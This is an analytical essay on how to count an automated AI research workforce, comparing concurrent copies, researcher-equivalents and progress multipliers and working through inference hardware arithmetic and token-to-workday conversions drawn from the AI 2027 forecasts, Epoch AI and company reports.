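# Counting AI agents as researchers: concurrent instances and researcher-equivalents as measures of an automated AI workforce

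## What a count of AI researchers claims

AI companies now use AI systems for a growing part of their own research, including writing code, running experiments and watching training runs for faults. Companies and forecasters express the amount of this work in units borrowed from human employment. They report the number of copies running at once, the days of agent work per day of human work, or the number of researcher-equivalents, meaning the number of human researchers of a stated skill who would produce the same work in the same time. These units are easy to confuse, and two people who agree on every fact about a company can describe its AI workforce with numbers that differ by a factor of twenty or more.

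*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the next few years of AI development through a month-by month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its successive systems, Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. In the March 2027 entry, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in parallel, which the forecast equates with 50,000 of the best human coders, each working thirty times faster than normal. The forecast states the effect on research separately, saying that OpenBrain's algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI.

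The forecasters have changed the date, which matters less here than the arithmetic. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. Kokotajlo has since moved his median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to gentic.news' *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*.

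### Models, copies and agents

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, which is slow and expensive, and the result is a file. In the scenario, Agent-3's file is about ten terabytes. Inference means running the trained model, which reads text and writes more text one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word.

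Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so the cost of an extra AI worker is just the chips and electricity needed to run it. A company has to train each human engineer separately, but once it has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese spies copy the weights of Agent-2 in under two hours, yet months later the Chinese company that received them still works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. In the scenario's compute supplement, the leading company in early 2027 uses 30% of its computing for training runs and 6% to run its entire automated research staff.

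The workers don't each need their own file either. Weights loaded onto a group of chips can serve many streams of work at once, each with its own context, the text that stream has read and written so far. Here, an instance, or copy, is one stream, so "200,000 copies" means 200,000 pieces of work in progress. The compute supplement instead uses "instance" for a loaded set of weights, and multiplies the number of instances by the number of streams each one serves to get the number of copies.

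An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a code editor or a terminal, to carry out a task over many steps. An agent can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the use of agents inside the company, includes subagents in its figures for how many agents a researcher runs at once. A single request may therefore add one agent or a dozen to the count, depending on how the software divides the job.

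### Four numbers, four quantities

The 200,000 is a concurrent count, meaning the number of agents running at the same moment. It is calculated from the available hardware and doesn't measure what the agents achieve. The hardware alone doesn't determine the count either, because the same chips can run more copies slowly or fewer copies fast. The compute supplement gives 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second for the first quarter of 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, uses 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second. The second workforce has a third fewer agents but produces about 16% more text.

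The 50,000 is a quality-adjusted equivalent. It converts 200,000 copies of Agent-3 into top human coders, which implies a rate of four copies per coder. A footnote to *AI 2027* gives a rate of roughly eight copies per coder, which would make 25,000 coders. A twofold discrepancy is tolerable in a scenario offered as a best guess, but a reader who wanted to check the 50,000 would not know which rate to use.

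The 50,000 are equivalents of the best human coder, and only in coding. Agent-3 remains weak at what AI researchers call research taste, the judgement of what to study and which experiments to run, and OpenBrain keeps its human engineers partly for that reason. A headline about "50,000 AI researchers" would therefore considerably overstate what the scenario describes.

The 30 is a serial speed, meaning how fast one worker gets through steps that must be done in order, relative to a human. The documents use it in two senses. In the footnote it is thinking speed, which matches the other figures: a chart in *AI 2027* takes human thought to run at ten words a second, and 400 tokens a second is about 300 words. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the speed of a "superhuman coder" by finished work. It completes tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's top coder would need, but it need not write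 or think thirty times as fast. An agent that writes thirty times as fast as a person but wastes nine tenths of what it writes on dead ends finishes its tasks only three times as fast. The four-to-one exchange rate seems to connect the two senses by converting 200,000 agents that think at thirty times human speed into 50,000 that finish tasks at that speed, though this is inferred from the numbers and the forecasters do not state it.

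The 4 is a progress multiplier, which measures the effect on research, while the other three numbers describe the workforce. A multiplier of 4 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in four weeks without it. The multiplier covers all parts of research, including waiting for experiments to run, which is one reason it is so small for such a large workforce. It excludes gains from using more computing power, which make up about half of AI progress, so the footnotes give a roughly twofold speed-up for AI progress as a whole. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a multiplier of 5 instead of the story's 4, and they call their figure a guess.

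The story's later figures show that the count is a poor measure of the effect. By June 2027 OpenBrain has 250,000 copies and a multiplier of 10. By September it has 300,000 copies of a new model, Agent-4, thinking at about fifty times human speed, and a multiplier of 50. In six months the number of copies has grown by half and the multiplier more than twelvefold. Most of the change comes from the models getting better at research, with some help from speed, so tracking only the number of copies would miss nearly all of it.

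### From copies to researcher-equivalents

A general conversion connects the workforce numbers:

**researcher-equivalents = copies × (hours run per day ÷ 8) × speed relative to a human × quality factor**

The first two terms together give agent-workdays per day. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime, whatever the agent achieves, so an agent that runs around the clock logs three a day. The speed term converts agent time into human time. The quality factor then adjusts for how the work compares with that of the chosen human, accounting for failed tasks, work that someone has to redo, and work that is adequate where the human's would have been excellent.

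The numbers from March 2027, with a quality factor of ¼ from the four-to-one rate, give 200,000 × 3 × 30 × ¼, or 4.5 million of the best human coders working ordinary days. If the thirtyfold speed already compares calendar days with calendar days, the 3 drops out and the total is 1.5 million. Neither total appears in *AI 2027*, and both are unreliable because the multiplication treats one worker at thirty times human speed as interchangeable with thirty workers at normal speed, which is wrong wherever one step has to wait for another. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify speed and number of agents separately. To meet their definition of a superhuman coder, a company must be able to run thirty times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing, and each agent must work at thirty times the speed of the top coder. On paper, that is nine hundred times the labour, but a forecaster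 given only the nine hundred could not recover the two thirties and would have a worse idea of how fast research would go.

Published figures often leave the conversion to researcher-equivalents incomplete. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This would be equivalent to three additional researchers only if the agents' speed times quality equalled one, and runtime alone gives no reason to think it does. *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) noted that the figure may sound like three additional researchers. That number would be far too low if the agents worked ten times as fast as a person and produced usable work half the time, and far too high if they spent their hours making no progress.

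Every term can be off by a large multiple. The examples so far include a twofold disagreement about how many copies make a coder and a threefold one about whose hours the speed refers to. Quality varies at least as much between kinds of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of training-run checks and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference systems. The success rate therefore varies about threefold with the choice of task. That range doesn't account for whether a success was as good as a skilled researcher's or how long it took a person to catch the failures.

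These errors multiply. If each of the four terms could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the result is typically uncertain by a factor of about nine. If they all lean the same way, the result is off by a factor of eighty-one. Independence is doubtful, though. On a fixed set of chips, too high a guess for copies tends to go with too low a guess for speed, so those errors partly offset each other. Speed and quality are more troublesome, because measuring speed by finished tasks already accounts for the agents' wasted steps, and lowering the quality factor for those steps would count them twice.

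### Who wants the number

Forecasters use the progress multiplier to estimate how soon one level of AI capability will follow another. Kokotajlo and Lifland first guess how long humans alone would need, then shorten that time by the multiplier, which rises along the way. They allow humans about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, with a 15% chance that no time is needed. With a multiplier that climbs from 5 to 25, the median falls to about four months. An error in the multiplier affects the forecast date more or less directly.

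They also want numbers specific enough for others to dispute. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes the scenario as a starting point that lets other people say which parts they think would or would not happen. He adds that the team settled the compute forecast early and used it in the story, while the takeoff forecast came later and mostly explained the team's reasoning. This may explain some of the mismatches between the story's numbers and those in the supplements. Vaguer forecasts are harder to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to infer what Anthropic's predicted "powerful AI" could automate before evaluating the prediction, working from a description that included running many copies at fairly high speed.

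Companies produce these counts about themselves. OpenAI says it does so to inform public debate, and argues that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting, among other things, how much AI research and development is done by AI, so that the public, outside evaluators and governments can see more of what happens inside the labs. So far, each company chooses its own units. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) compares the hours of interactive agents with those of employees, and OpenAI's November follow-up also compares agent usage with the cost of human labour. A company has reasons to prefer a large figure for investors and a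 small one for regulators, and it could produce either by changing how it converts agent activity into human terms.

Governments want a warning early enough to act on. In *AI 2027*, the White House finds a twofold or threefold research speed-up easy to dismiss, as though OpenBrain had hired some good personal assistants, and grasps the situation only once AI systems dominate the research. A threshold fixed in advance is the obvious remedy, but it requires a more exact count than a forecast does, because a forecaster can widen the error bars while a legal threshold must put a company on one side or the other. A rule that took effect at 100,000 agents would cover OpenBrain if its workforce were counted as 200,000 copies but not if it were counted as 50,000 coders, even though both figures describe the same chips doing the same work.

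## Estimating copies and speed from the chips available

A running agent occupies memory on a chip, and every token it writes takes some of the chip's time. The hardware therefore limits the size of an AI workforce, and anyone with the specifications can calculate that limit. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute supplement to *AI 2027*, gives enough of the calculation for a reader to redo it by hand.

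### The hardware

Dean measures computing power in H100-equivalents, or multiples of the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The leading company in the forecast averages 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the fourth. It uses 6% of this computing power to run automated researchers, which is about 400,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter and, with generous rounding, 1 million in the fourth.

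The 6% is Dean's judgement about how much computing power it would be useful to give agents. Dean sets it no higher because a company with more agents would have plenty of research labour but too little computing power left for experiments. A company that disagreed could double its agent workforce without buying more chips by giving agents another 6% of its computing power.

The agents run on an in-house inference chip that nobody had built when Dean wrote. It can do as much arithmetic as 100 H100s. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor, is 720 terabytes a second, equal to that of 200 H100s. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory and costs $600,000. The company has about 4,000 of these chips for its agents in the first quarter and 10,000 in the fourth.

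The forecast relies on an invented chip, but a real product comes close to it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate by a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the specifications of Nvidia's GB300 rack. The rack is a cabinet of 72 linked chips with 20.7 terabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second. Five thousand racks would match the bandwidth of Dean's 4,000 chips, and Nvidia had sold about 21,000 racks by the end of 2025.

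### Batching and the KV cache

In the simplest design, a model uses all of its weights to calculate each token. The weights don't fit on the processor, so it has to read them from memory again for each token. Dean's model has 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each. A chip that moves 720 terabytes a second can read all of them 144 times a second, so an agent with the chip to itself would write at most 144 tokens a second. The chip's arithmetic units would spend more than 99% of that time waiting for data.

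Batching uses the time the chip would otherwise spend waiting for weights. Once a weight has reached the processor, the chip can apply it to many agents' tokens before fetching the next weight. One pass through the weights can then produce a token for each of a hundred agents instead of for just one. The number of agents that share a pass is the batch size.

The batch can't grow indefinitely, because each agent also needs its own memory. To write the next token, the model uses information about every earlier token in the agent's context. The system stores this information in a KV cache, as two lists of numbers per token called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time. The cache grows with the context, and the chip has to read all of it for every token the agent writes. Batching lets many agents share each read of the weights, but the chip still has to read each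 agent's cache separately.

Dean assumes an average context of 20,000 tokens and a cache that works out at 25 gigabytes per agent.

### Two ways to run 1,000 chips

Dean works through two extremes for 1,000 chips. The first maximizes the number of copies by loading the full model onto every chip. The weights take 5 of each chip's 17.8 terabytes, Dean sets aside 1.8 for other purposes, and the remaining 11 hold the caches of 440 agents, for a total of 440,000 copies across all the chips. To write one token for every agent, a chip reads 5 terabytes of weights and 11 of cache. It reads 720 terabytes a second, so each agent writes 45 tokens a second.

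To get the fastest copies, the company spreads one set of weights over a group of ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group. A thousand chips make a hundred groups, which run 1,000 copies in total. Each round now moves only about 5.3 terabytes, and the ten chips read at a combined 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy generates 1,350 tokens a second.

The first arrangement has 440 times as many workers as the second, but each works at one thirtieth of the speed. Its 440,000 copies, at 45 tokens a second each, write 19.8 million tokens a second in total, while the second's 1,000 copies, at 1,350 each, write 1.35 million. The fast arrangement produces less than a tenth as much text because each group reads 5 terabytes of weights to produce just ten tokens. Both arrangements run the same model on the same chips, and the operator can switch between them by changing a setting.

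One formula covers both extremes and everything between them:

**tokens per second for each agent = chips in a group × 720 ÷ (5 + 0.025 × agents in the group)**

The 5 is the weights and the 0.025 is one agent's cache, both in terabytes. Applied to the 4,000 chips of early 2027, the formula also recovers the figures that the *AI 2027* documents publish:

| Chips in a group | Agents in a group | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
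|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 1,760,000 | 45 | 79 million |
| 4 | 300 | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| 9 | 450 | 200,000 | 400 | 80 million |
| 10 | 10 | 4,000 | 1,350 | 5.4 million |

The second row is Dean's forecast for the first quarter, and the third is the workforce in the takeoff supplement by Kokotajlo and Lifland. The group sizes in those two rows are reconstructions, but they fit almost exactly. The two documents' figures for the size of OpenBrain's workforce appeared to conflict, but on this arithmetic they describe the same machines run at two different settings.

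The third row is faster than the second and also produces more text, which seems to contradict the lesson of the extremes. In the formula, total output depends only on how many agents share each pass through the weights, so pooling more chips into a group makes every agent faster without reducing total output, as long as the batch stays large. On real hardware, pooling adds overhead because the chips in a group have to exchange results at every step. Dean acknowledges that the calculation leaves out much of this overhead and expects it to make little difference, but measurements from 2026 suggest otherwise.

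### The forecast for 2027

Dean speculates that the company will value the number of copies and their speed about equally, and picks a point in the middle of the range for each quarter. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from Dean's figures.

| 2027 | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Model size (weights) | Multiple of human thinking speed | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
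| First quarter | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 17 | 69 million |
| Second quarter | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 22 | 116 million |
| Third quarter | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 27 | 180 million |
| Fourth quarter | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 32 | 258 million |

Dean sums up the year as about 300,000 copies running at about 20 times human thinking speed. The scenario assumes that humans think at ten words a second, which makes 230 tokens a second 17 times human speed and 290 tokens a second 22 times, so "about 20" describes the first half of the year. The accuracy of every multiple in the table depends on whether ten words a second is a fair figure for human thought.

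The summary at the top of Dean's forecast gives a higher figure for the end of 2027, 1 million copies at 50 times human speed, on the same 6% of the company's computing. That comes to about 670 million tokens a second, 2.6 times what the quarterly forecast allows. If each agent still had a 25-gigabyte cache, ten thousand of Dean's chips could not reach that rate at any setting, because reading the caches alone would limit them to 288 million tokens a second. The higher figure requires agents that need less than half as much memory traffic per token. Dean makes it conditional on big gains in algorithmic efficiency, and may have this reduction in mind. Anyone quoting the forecast should say which figure they mean.

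### How well the inputs hold up

The figure of 25 gigabytes of cache per agent doesn't follow from the model Dean describes. That model has 250 layers, each of which represents a token as a list of 50,000 numbers. A standard design stores one key and one value of that length in every layer, or 25 million numbers per token. For a context of 20,000 tokens, the cache would take up 250 gigabytes at half a byte per number, or 500 at one byte. A chip would then hold 44 or 22 agents, respectively, instead of 440.

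The forecast holds if the model compresses its cache by a factor of ten or twenty, and current models do compress theirs. Epoch AI bases its estimate on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, whose cache takes 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens it would take 0.7 gigabytes, about a thirty-sixth of Dean's 25 gigabytes. The comparison is loose because Kimi is a much smaller model, but Dean's figure looks high for a model designed to be cheap to run. The error could be a factor of ten or more in either direction.

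The number of agents that fit in memory is inversely proportional to the length of their contexts. If each agent had a context of 128,000 tokens instead of 20,000, Dean's chip would hold 69 agents, and 1,000 chips would run 69,000 copies instead of 440,000. Epoch AI cites evidence that a typical request in agentic coding contains about 25,000 tokens, close to Dean's assumption, but adds that coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built a hardware benchmark from agentic coding traffic because the older tests, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, no longer resembled real use. The benchmark's traffic has contexts of up to a million tokens, many turns, frequent tool calls and bursts of subagents.

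That traffic also makes it harder to say what counts as a copy. An agent waiting for a test to finish writes nothing, so an operator can move its cache to slower memory and run another agent in its place. Dean's copies write continuously, so a company that also counted agents paused partway through a task could report many more than the formula allows.

Dean treats bandwidth as the only limit on speed. That is reasonable for small batches, but the 440,000-copy extreme also reaches the limit on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so 19,800 tokens a second on one chip require about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A chip equivalent to 100 H100s can do about that many if four-bit arithmetic runs four times as fast as 16-bit, but it would have to run at full capacity without a break, which processors don't do. Epoch AI got a figure of 65% of full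 capacity when it fitted its own model of inference to 111 test runs on Nvidia hardware.

Agents also need arithmetic to read their input. A request with 25,000 tokens in and 1,000 out would take about 26 times the arithmetic of the output alone if the model had to process all the input afresh. Most of the input is usually cached from earlier turns, though, and Quilici and colleagues report a cached share of more than 95% in their benchmark. That leaves at most 1,250 new tokens to read for every 1,000 written, which can still more than double the arithmetic. Dean's chip has no arithmetic capacity to spare for this, but a GB300 rack, with 2.7 times as much, would.

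The same fit gives an efficiency of 30% for bandwidth, which accounts for the time chips spend passing data to each other. It also gives a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. Dean's calculation uses the full rated bandwidth and no delay. The delay has little effect on an agent writing 45 tokens a second, but it alone limits any agent to 200 steps a second, so an agent can't reach 1,350 tokens a second without further techniques.

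With both corrections, the 300,000 copies forecast for early 2027 would each generate about 50 tokens a second instead of 230. Operators can recover some of the loss through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this roughly triples generation speed at a given batch size. Each copy would then generate at most about 150 tokens a second, or somewhere between 4 and 12 times human thinking speed.

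These corrections come from one family of models on present-day chips, and engineers are working to reduce these delays. SemiAnalysis, the chip-research firm whose benchmark data Epoch AI used, reports in its *InferenceX Articles* up to 500 tokens a second per user for a model with 744 billion weights on a single server. The software compiles the whole writing step into one continuous program, which removes much of the waiting. According to SemiAnalysis, memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation of chips, but the delay in reaching memory has not improved. If that continues, new hardware will keep increasing the number of copies more easily than the speed of each copy.

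Shrinking the model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion reduces the memory the weights take up to 1 terabyte. This only increases the number of agents the chip has room for from 440 to 600, still at 45 tokens a second, because most of the memory was already going to the caches. A smaller model usually has a smaller cache as well, and most of the gain would come from that.

### What today's chips can run

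Epoch AI instead estimated how many tokens existing chips could produce. It assumed that all 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, served Kimi K2.6 to users who expect at least 35 tokens a second.

The method improves on Dean's by treating reading and writing as separate stages. A chip can read all the tokens of an input in parallel, so arithmetic limits reading, while bandwidth limits writing. Operators overlap the two stages, so that while one batch is writing, the idle arithmetic units read another batch's input. Total output then rises with batch size until arithmetic becomes the limit, at about 870 simultaneous requests per GB200 rack when each has 8,000 tokens of input, or about 130 when each has 25,000. Beyond that point, adding requests slows each one down without increasing total output.

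The estimates depend heavily on context length. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion at 25,000 and 500 million at 128,000. Dividing by the minimum speed of 35 tokens a second gives at most 570 million, 170 million and 14 million simultaneous streams. Even if a regulator knew every chip in the world and the exact model running on it, the number of copies would still be uncertain by a factor of forty. The true spread is probably smaller, because Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange and so leaves out the computation that long contexts save by reusing cached input.

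At 25,000 tokens of input, Epoch AI's total comes to 125,000 tokens a second per rack. Dean's first-quarter figure is about 17,000 per chip, on hardware of similar size, for a model with ten times the weights. Only Epoch AI's figure accounts for real inefficiencies, so Dean's looks somewhat optimistic.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation to count agents. It estimates how many chips the industry could make from 2025 through 2027, based on forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. It then multiplies that number by how many agents each chip can run. With the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If each agent works nonstop, or 168 hours a week compared with an employee's 40, that range corresponds to roughly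 33 million to 167 million agents. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

Dean's forecast agrees with the lower part of that range on the number of copies. Its 600,000 copies in late 2027 use 1% of the world's computing power, so all of it would run 60 million. But each copy writes 430 tokens a second, whereas leading models wrote about 30 to 60 through their ordinary services when Epoch AI checked in spring 2026. If the agents Li and Bye have in mind run at roughly the speed of those services, the amount of work the two forecasts describe differs several-fold, even though their headcounts are similar.

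### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

Dean expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The gap may be closing, because Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put growth in newly added capacity at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Dean forecast 3.4-fold annual growth for the leading company, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year.

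Capacity for running agents has grown faster still. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li found that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with an index that Li designed to account for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). Six months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, reasoning that arithmetic would be the limit in the long run.

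The difference between 4.6 and 2.6 is a problem for anyone who estimates the number of agents from a stock of H100-equivalents. Dean's forecast implies a useful ratio of about three copies for every four H100-equivalents in early 2027. But if each unit of computing power can support 77% more agent work than it could a year before, an analyst who applied last year's ratio to this year's chips would miss more than two fifths of the capacity. Dean anticipated the direction of this change by imagining a chip with twice the H100's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic.

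The *AI 2027* group's later changes of date also affect the count. Kokotajlo's more recent median of mid-2028 is about fifteen months after the story's March 2027. If the leading company's computing power kept growing 3.4-fold a year, it would by then have 4.6 times as many chips, and the same 6% share would run about 1.4 million copies of the same model at the same speed. That is probably too many, since Dean expects limits on silicon wafer production to slow the growth of chip supply after 2027. Even so, a later milestone means a larger workforce, so a forecaster who moves the date also has to recalculate the number of copies.

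## Converting tokens into human working days

Hardware calculations give output in tokens per second. Converting this into a number of human workers requires an estimate of how many tokens correspond to one person's working day. The estimates in use differ several hundredfold, far more than any of the hardware inputs do.

### OpenAI's capacity in 2025

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) used this conversion to estimate that OpenAI could deploy 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate is for about September 2025, when OpenAI's main model was GPT-5. It assumes that OpenAI could switch all the hardware it used for running models to running digital workers, although that hardware was serving customers.

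They estimated the number of tokens in two ways. The first used computing capacity. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for roughly 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which allows between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second used ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers' software, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. A mixture of the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

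Denain and colleagues thought this plausible because Google's models reportedly handled about 35 trillion tokens a day. The comparison is loose because, as Epoch AI judged in its later estimate of global capacity, Google's totals very likely include text the models read as well as text they write. If the models read eight tokens for each one they write, a ratio Epoch AI uses for general traffic, they would write only about 4 trillion of the 35 trillion tokens.

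The 19 trillion figure is also out of date. By May 2026 Google was reporting 1.2 billion tokens a second, or about 104 trillion a day, and Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens processed was growing around tenfold a year.

### Thinking speed, finished tasks and brains

The simplest conversion treats a token written by a model as equal to a token of human thought. Denain and colleagues assume that people think at 380 words a minute, which comes to about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers. This assumes that people think in words, at full speed, all day, and that a model's token advances the work as much as a person's does.

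Their alternative estimate starts from completed tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a set of software tasks and knows how long each one takes a skilled person. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Eight such hours come to between 0.8 million and 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would do a day's work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. This rate counts everything the model wrote on the way to an answer, including detours. The estimate assumes, though, that a working day is equivalent to eight separate one-hour tasks, and that other work uses tokens at the same rate as METR's software tasks.

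A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour. At that rate, GPT-5 used between 3 and 33 tokens for each token of human thought on these tasks. This ratio accounts for the whole gap between the two estimates. Denain and colleagues note that the ratio reverses for translation, where GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time converts to, and they give this as a reason not to rely on either rate alone.

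Some earlier estimates skipped tokens and divided the available computation by a guess at the human brain's computation. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day equal about 100,000 people working 24 hours a day, or about 350,000 working eight-hour days. An H100 also performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so this method is close to counting chips and subtracting their unused capacity. The method assumes that an operation on a chip is as useful as one in a brain. Nobody knows whether that is true, and the figure for the brain is also very uncertain.

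All of these rates can be applied to the workforce in *AI 2027*. Dean derives 300,000 copies from the hardware, which together generate about 6 trillion tokens a day at 230 tokens a second each.

| Exchange rate | Tokens per human workday | Workers, OpenAI in 2025 | Workers, *AI 2027* in early 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million | 25 million |
| METR tasks | 0.8–8 million | 2.4–24 million | 0.75–7.5 million |
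| Brain computation | varies with the model | 100,000 | 1.4 million |

The two token-based rates put the scenario's workforce at 750,000 and 25 million, a 33-fold difference for the same machines. Dean assumes that humans think at ten words a second, about 1.6 times the Epoch AI figure. That rate would give a workforce of 16 million.

OpenAI's 2025 hardware produced three times as many tokens as the fictional company's, but the brain method makes the fictional workforce more than ten times larger, because Dean's model uses far more computation per token. It has 10 trillion weights and needs about 20 trillion operations per token, at least 33 times what GPT-5 needed. A brain-based count therefore rises with the computation a model uses per token, whether or not the model does better work.

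*AI 2027* implies a rate for converting tokens into working days, although it doesn't state one in these terms. Its 200,000 copies, at 400 tokens a second, write 6.9 trillion tokens a day. Its other figures put their output at 4.5 million human working days a day, which gives about 1.5 million tokens per working day, or 4.6 million if the thirtyfold speed already counts work done overnight. Both figures fall inside the range from METR's tasks, so the scenario's conversion looks reasonable by the standards of 2025, although METR's tasks are much less demanding than the work of the best coder at an AI company.

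The published median of 7 million combines the thinking-speed and task-based estimates. It falls near the middle of the task-based range, whereas the geometric midpoint between the two methods would be about 25 million. The top of the 90% interval is 750 times the bottom, so the median is useful as an order of magnitude at best.

In their post, Denain and colleagues wrongly describe the brain-based figure of 100,000 as around 500 times smaller than their own median estimate of 7 million. It is only about 70 times smaller, and a ratio of 500 would require a median of about 50 million. The post's abstract mentions "tens of millions" of workers, so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

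### Rereading and cached input

An exchange rate between tokens and working days must specify which tokens count. This matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent works in many short turns. At each turn, its software sends the model the whole session so far, including instructions, files, earlier output and test results, so the model reads the same text repeatedly.

Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, traced one engineer's use of the coding agent Claude Code over ten weeks and 752 task requests. The main sessions used 993 million tokens. Cached reads, which are text the system had already processed and stored, made up 94.8% of these tokens, and output made up 0.36%, or 3.6 million, so the agent read about 260 cached tokens for every token it wrote.

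At 240,000 tokens per day of human work, the full total would represent 4,100 days and the output alone 15. The ten weeks contained about 50 working days, so the full total would equal the work of about 80 full-time workers, and the output alone about 0.3 of one. The task-based rate should apply to output, since Denain and colleagues price those tokens at $10 per million output tokens, and it gives between half a day and four and a half days of human work. That seems low for 752 requests, even though many were questions that needed no tools, which suggests that a rate measured on GPT-5 doesn't carry over to the newer models this engineer used.

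The amount of rereading depends on how people organise their sessions. Cached reads grew from 70,000 tokens per turn at the start of a session to 372,000 at the end, while output per turn stayed about the same. An engineer who keeps one session open all day will therefore use far more tokens than one who starts a new one for each task, without necessarily getting more done.

The ratio of input to output tokens also varies between deployments. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports 15.3 billion input tokens and 20 million output tokens for a coding agent running on Anthropic's Opus, or about 760 to one. With GLM, an open-weight model on the company's own hardware, the ratio was about 180 to one. The two periods covered different work, so the difference can't be attributed to the models alone, but a conversion based on total tokens would give Opus about four times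 as many working days as GLM for the same number of output tokens.

Cached tokens still use hardware. Providers charge about a tenth as much for them as for fresh input, according to *Agentic-imodels* (2026). Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that a typical request in their trace used 11.5 watt-hours, compared with 0.66 if cached tokens used no energy and 30 if the model had processed them as fresh input. Nobody has checked their energy model against real measurements at such long contexts. Estimates of how many agents a set of chips can run therefore have to include cached reading, but estimates of how much work the agents do should not.

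Company totals rarely separate input tokens from output tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion input and output tokens combined in one month, or about 24 million per employee per day. At the thinking-speed rate, that would equal nearly a hundred digital workers per employee. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for each output token and estimates about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. That equals four workers at the thinking-speed rate, or between an eighth of a worker and 1.25 workers based on METR's tasks.

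Token totals can also be too low. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main session's log recorded only the last internal call of each subagent, which understated subagents' token use tenfold. If a company counted its AI workforce from such logs, moving more work to subagents could make that workforce appear to shrink.

### Other causes of token inflation

Output tokens are a better basis for comparison, but their number also changes for reasons unrelated to the amount of work done. Models that reason before they answer produce extra text that people may never read. Dean's estimate of how OpenAI's staff used AI in 2024 assumes about eight reasoning tokens for each answer token. Raising that to sixteen would nearly double the size of a workforce measured by thinking speed, even if the answers stayed the same. Longer reasoning often improves answers, but measuring the improvement requires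 a test on finished tasks.

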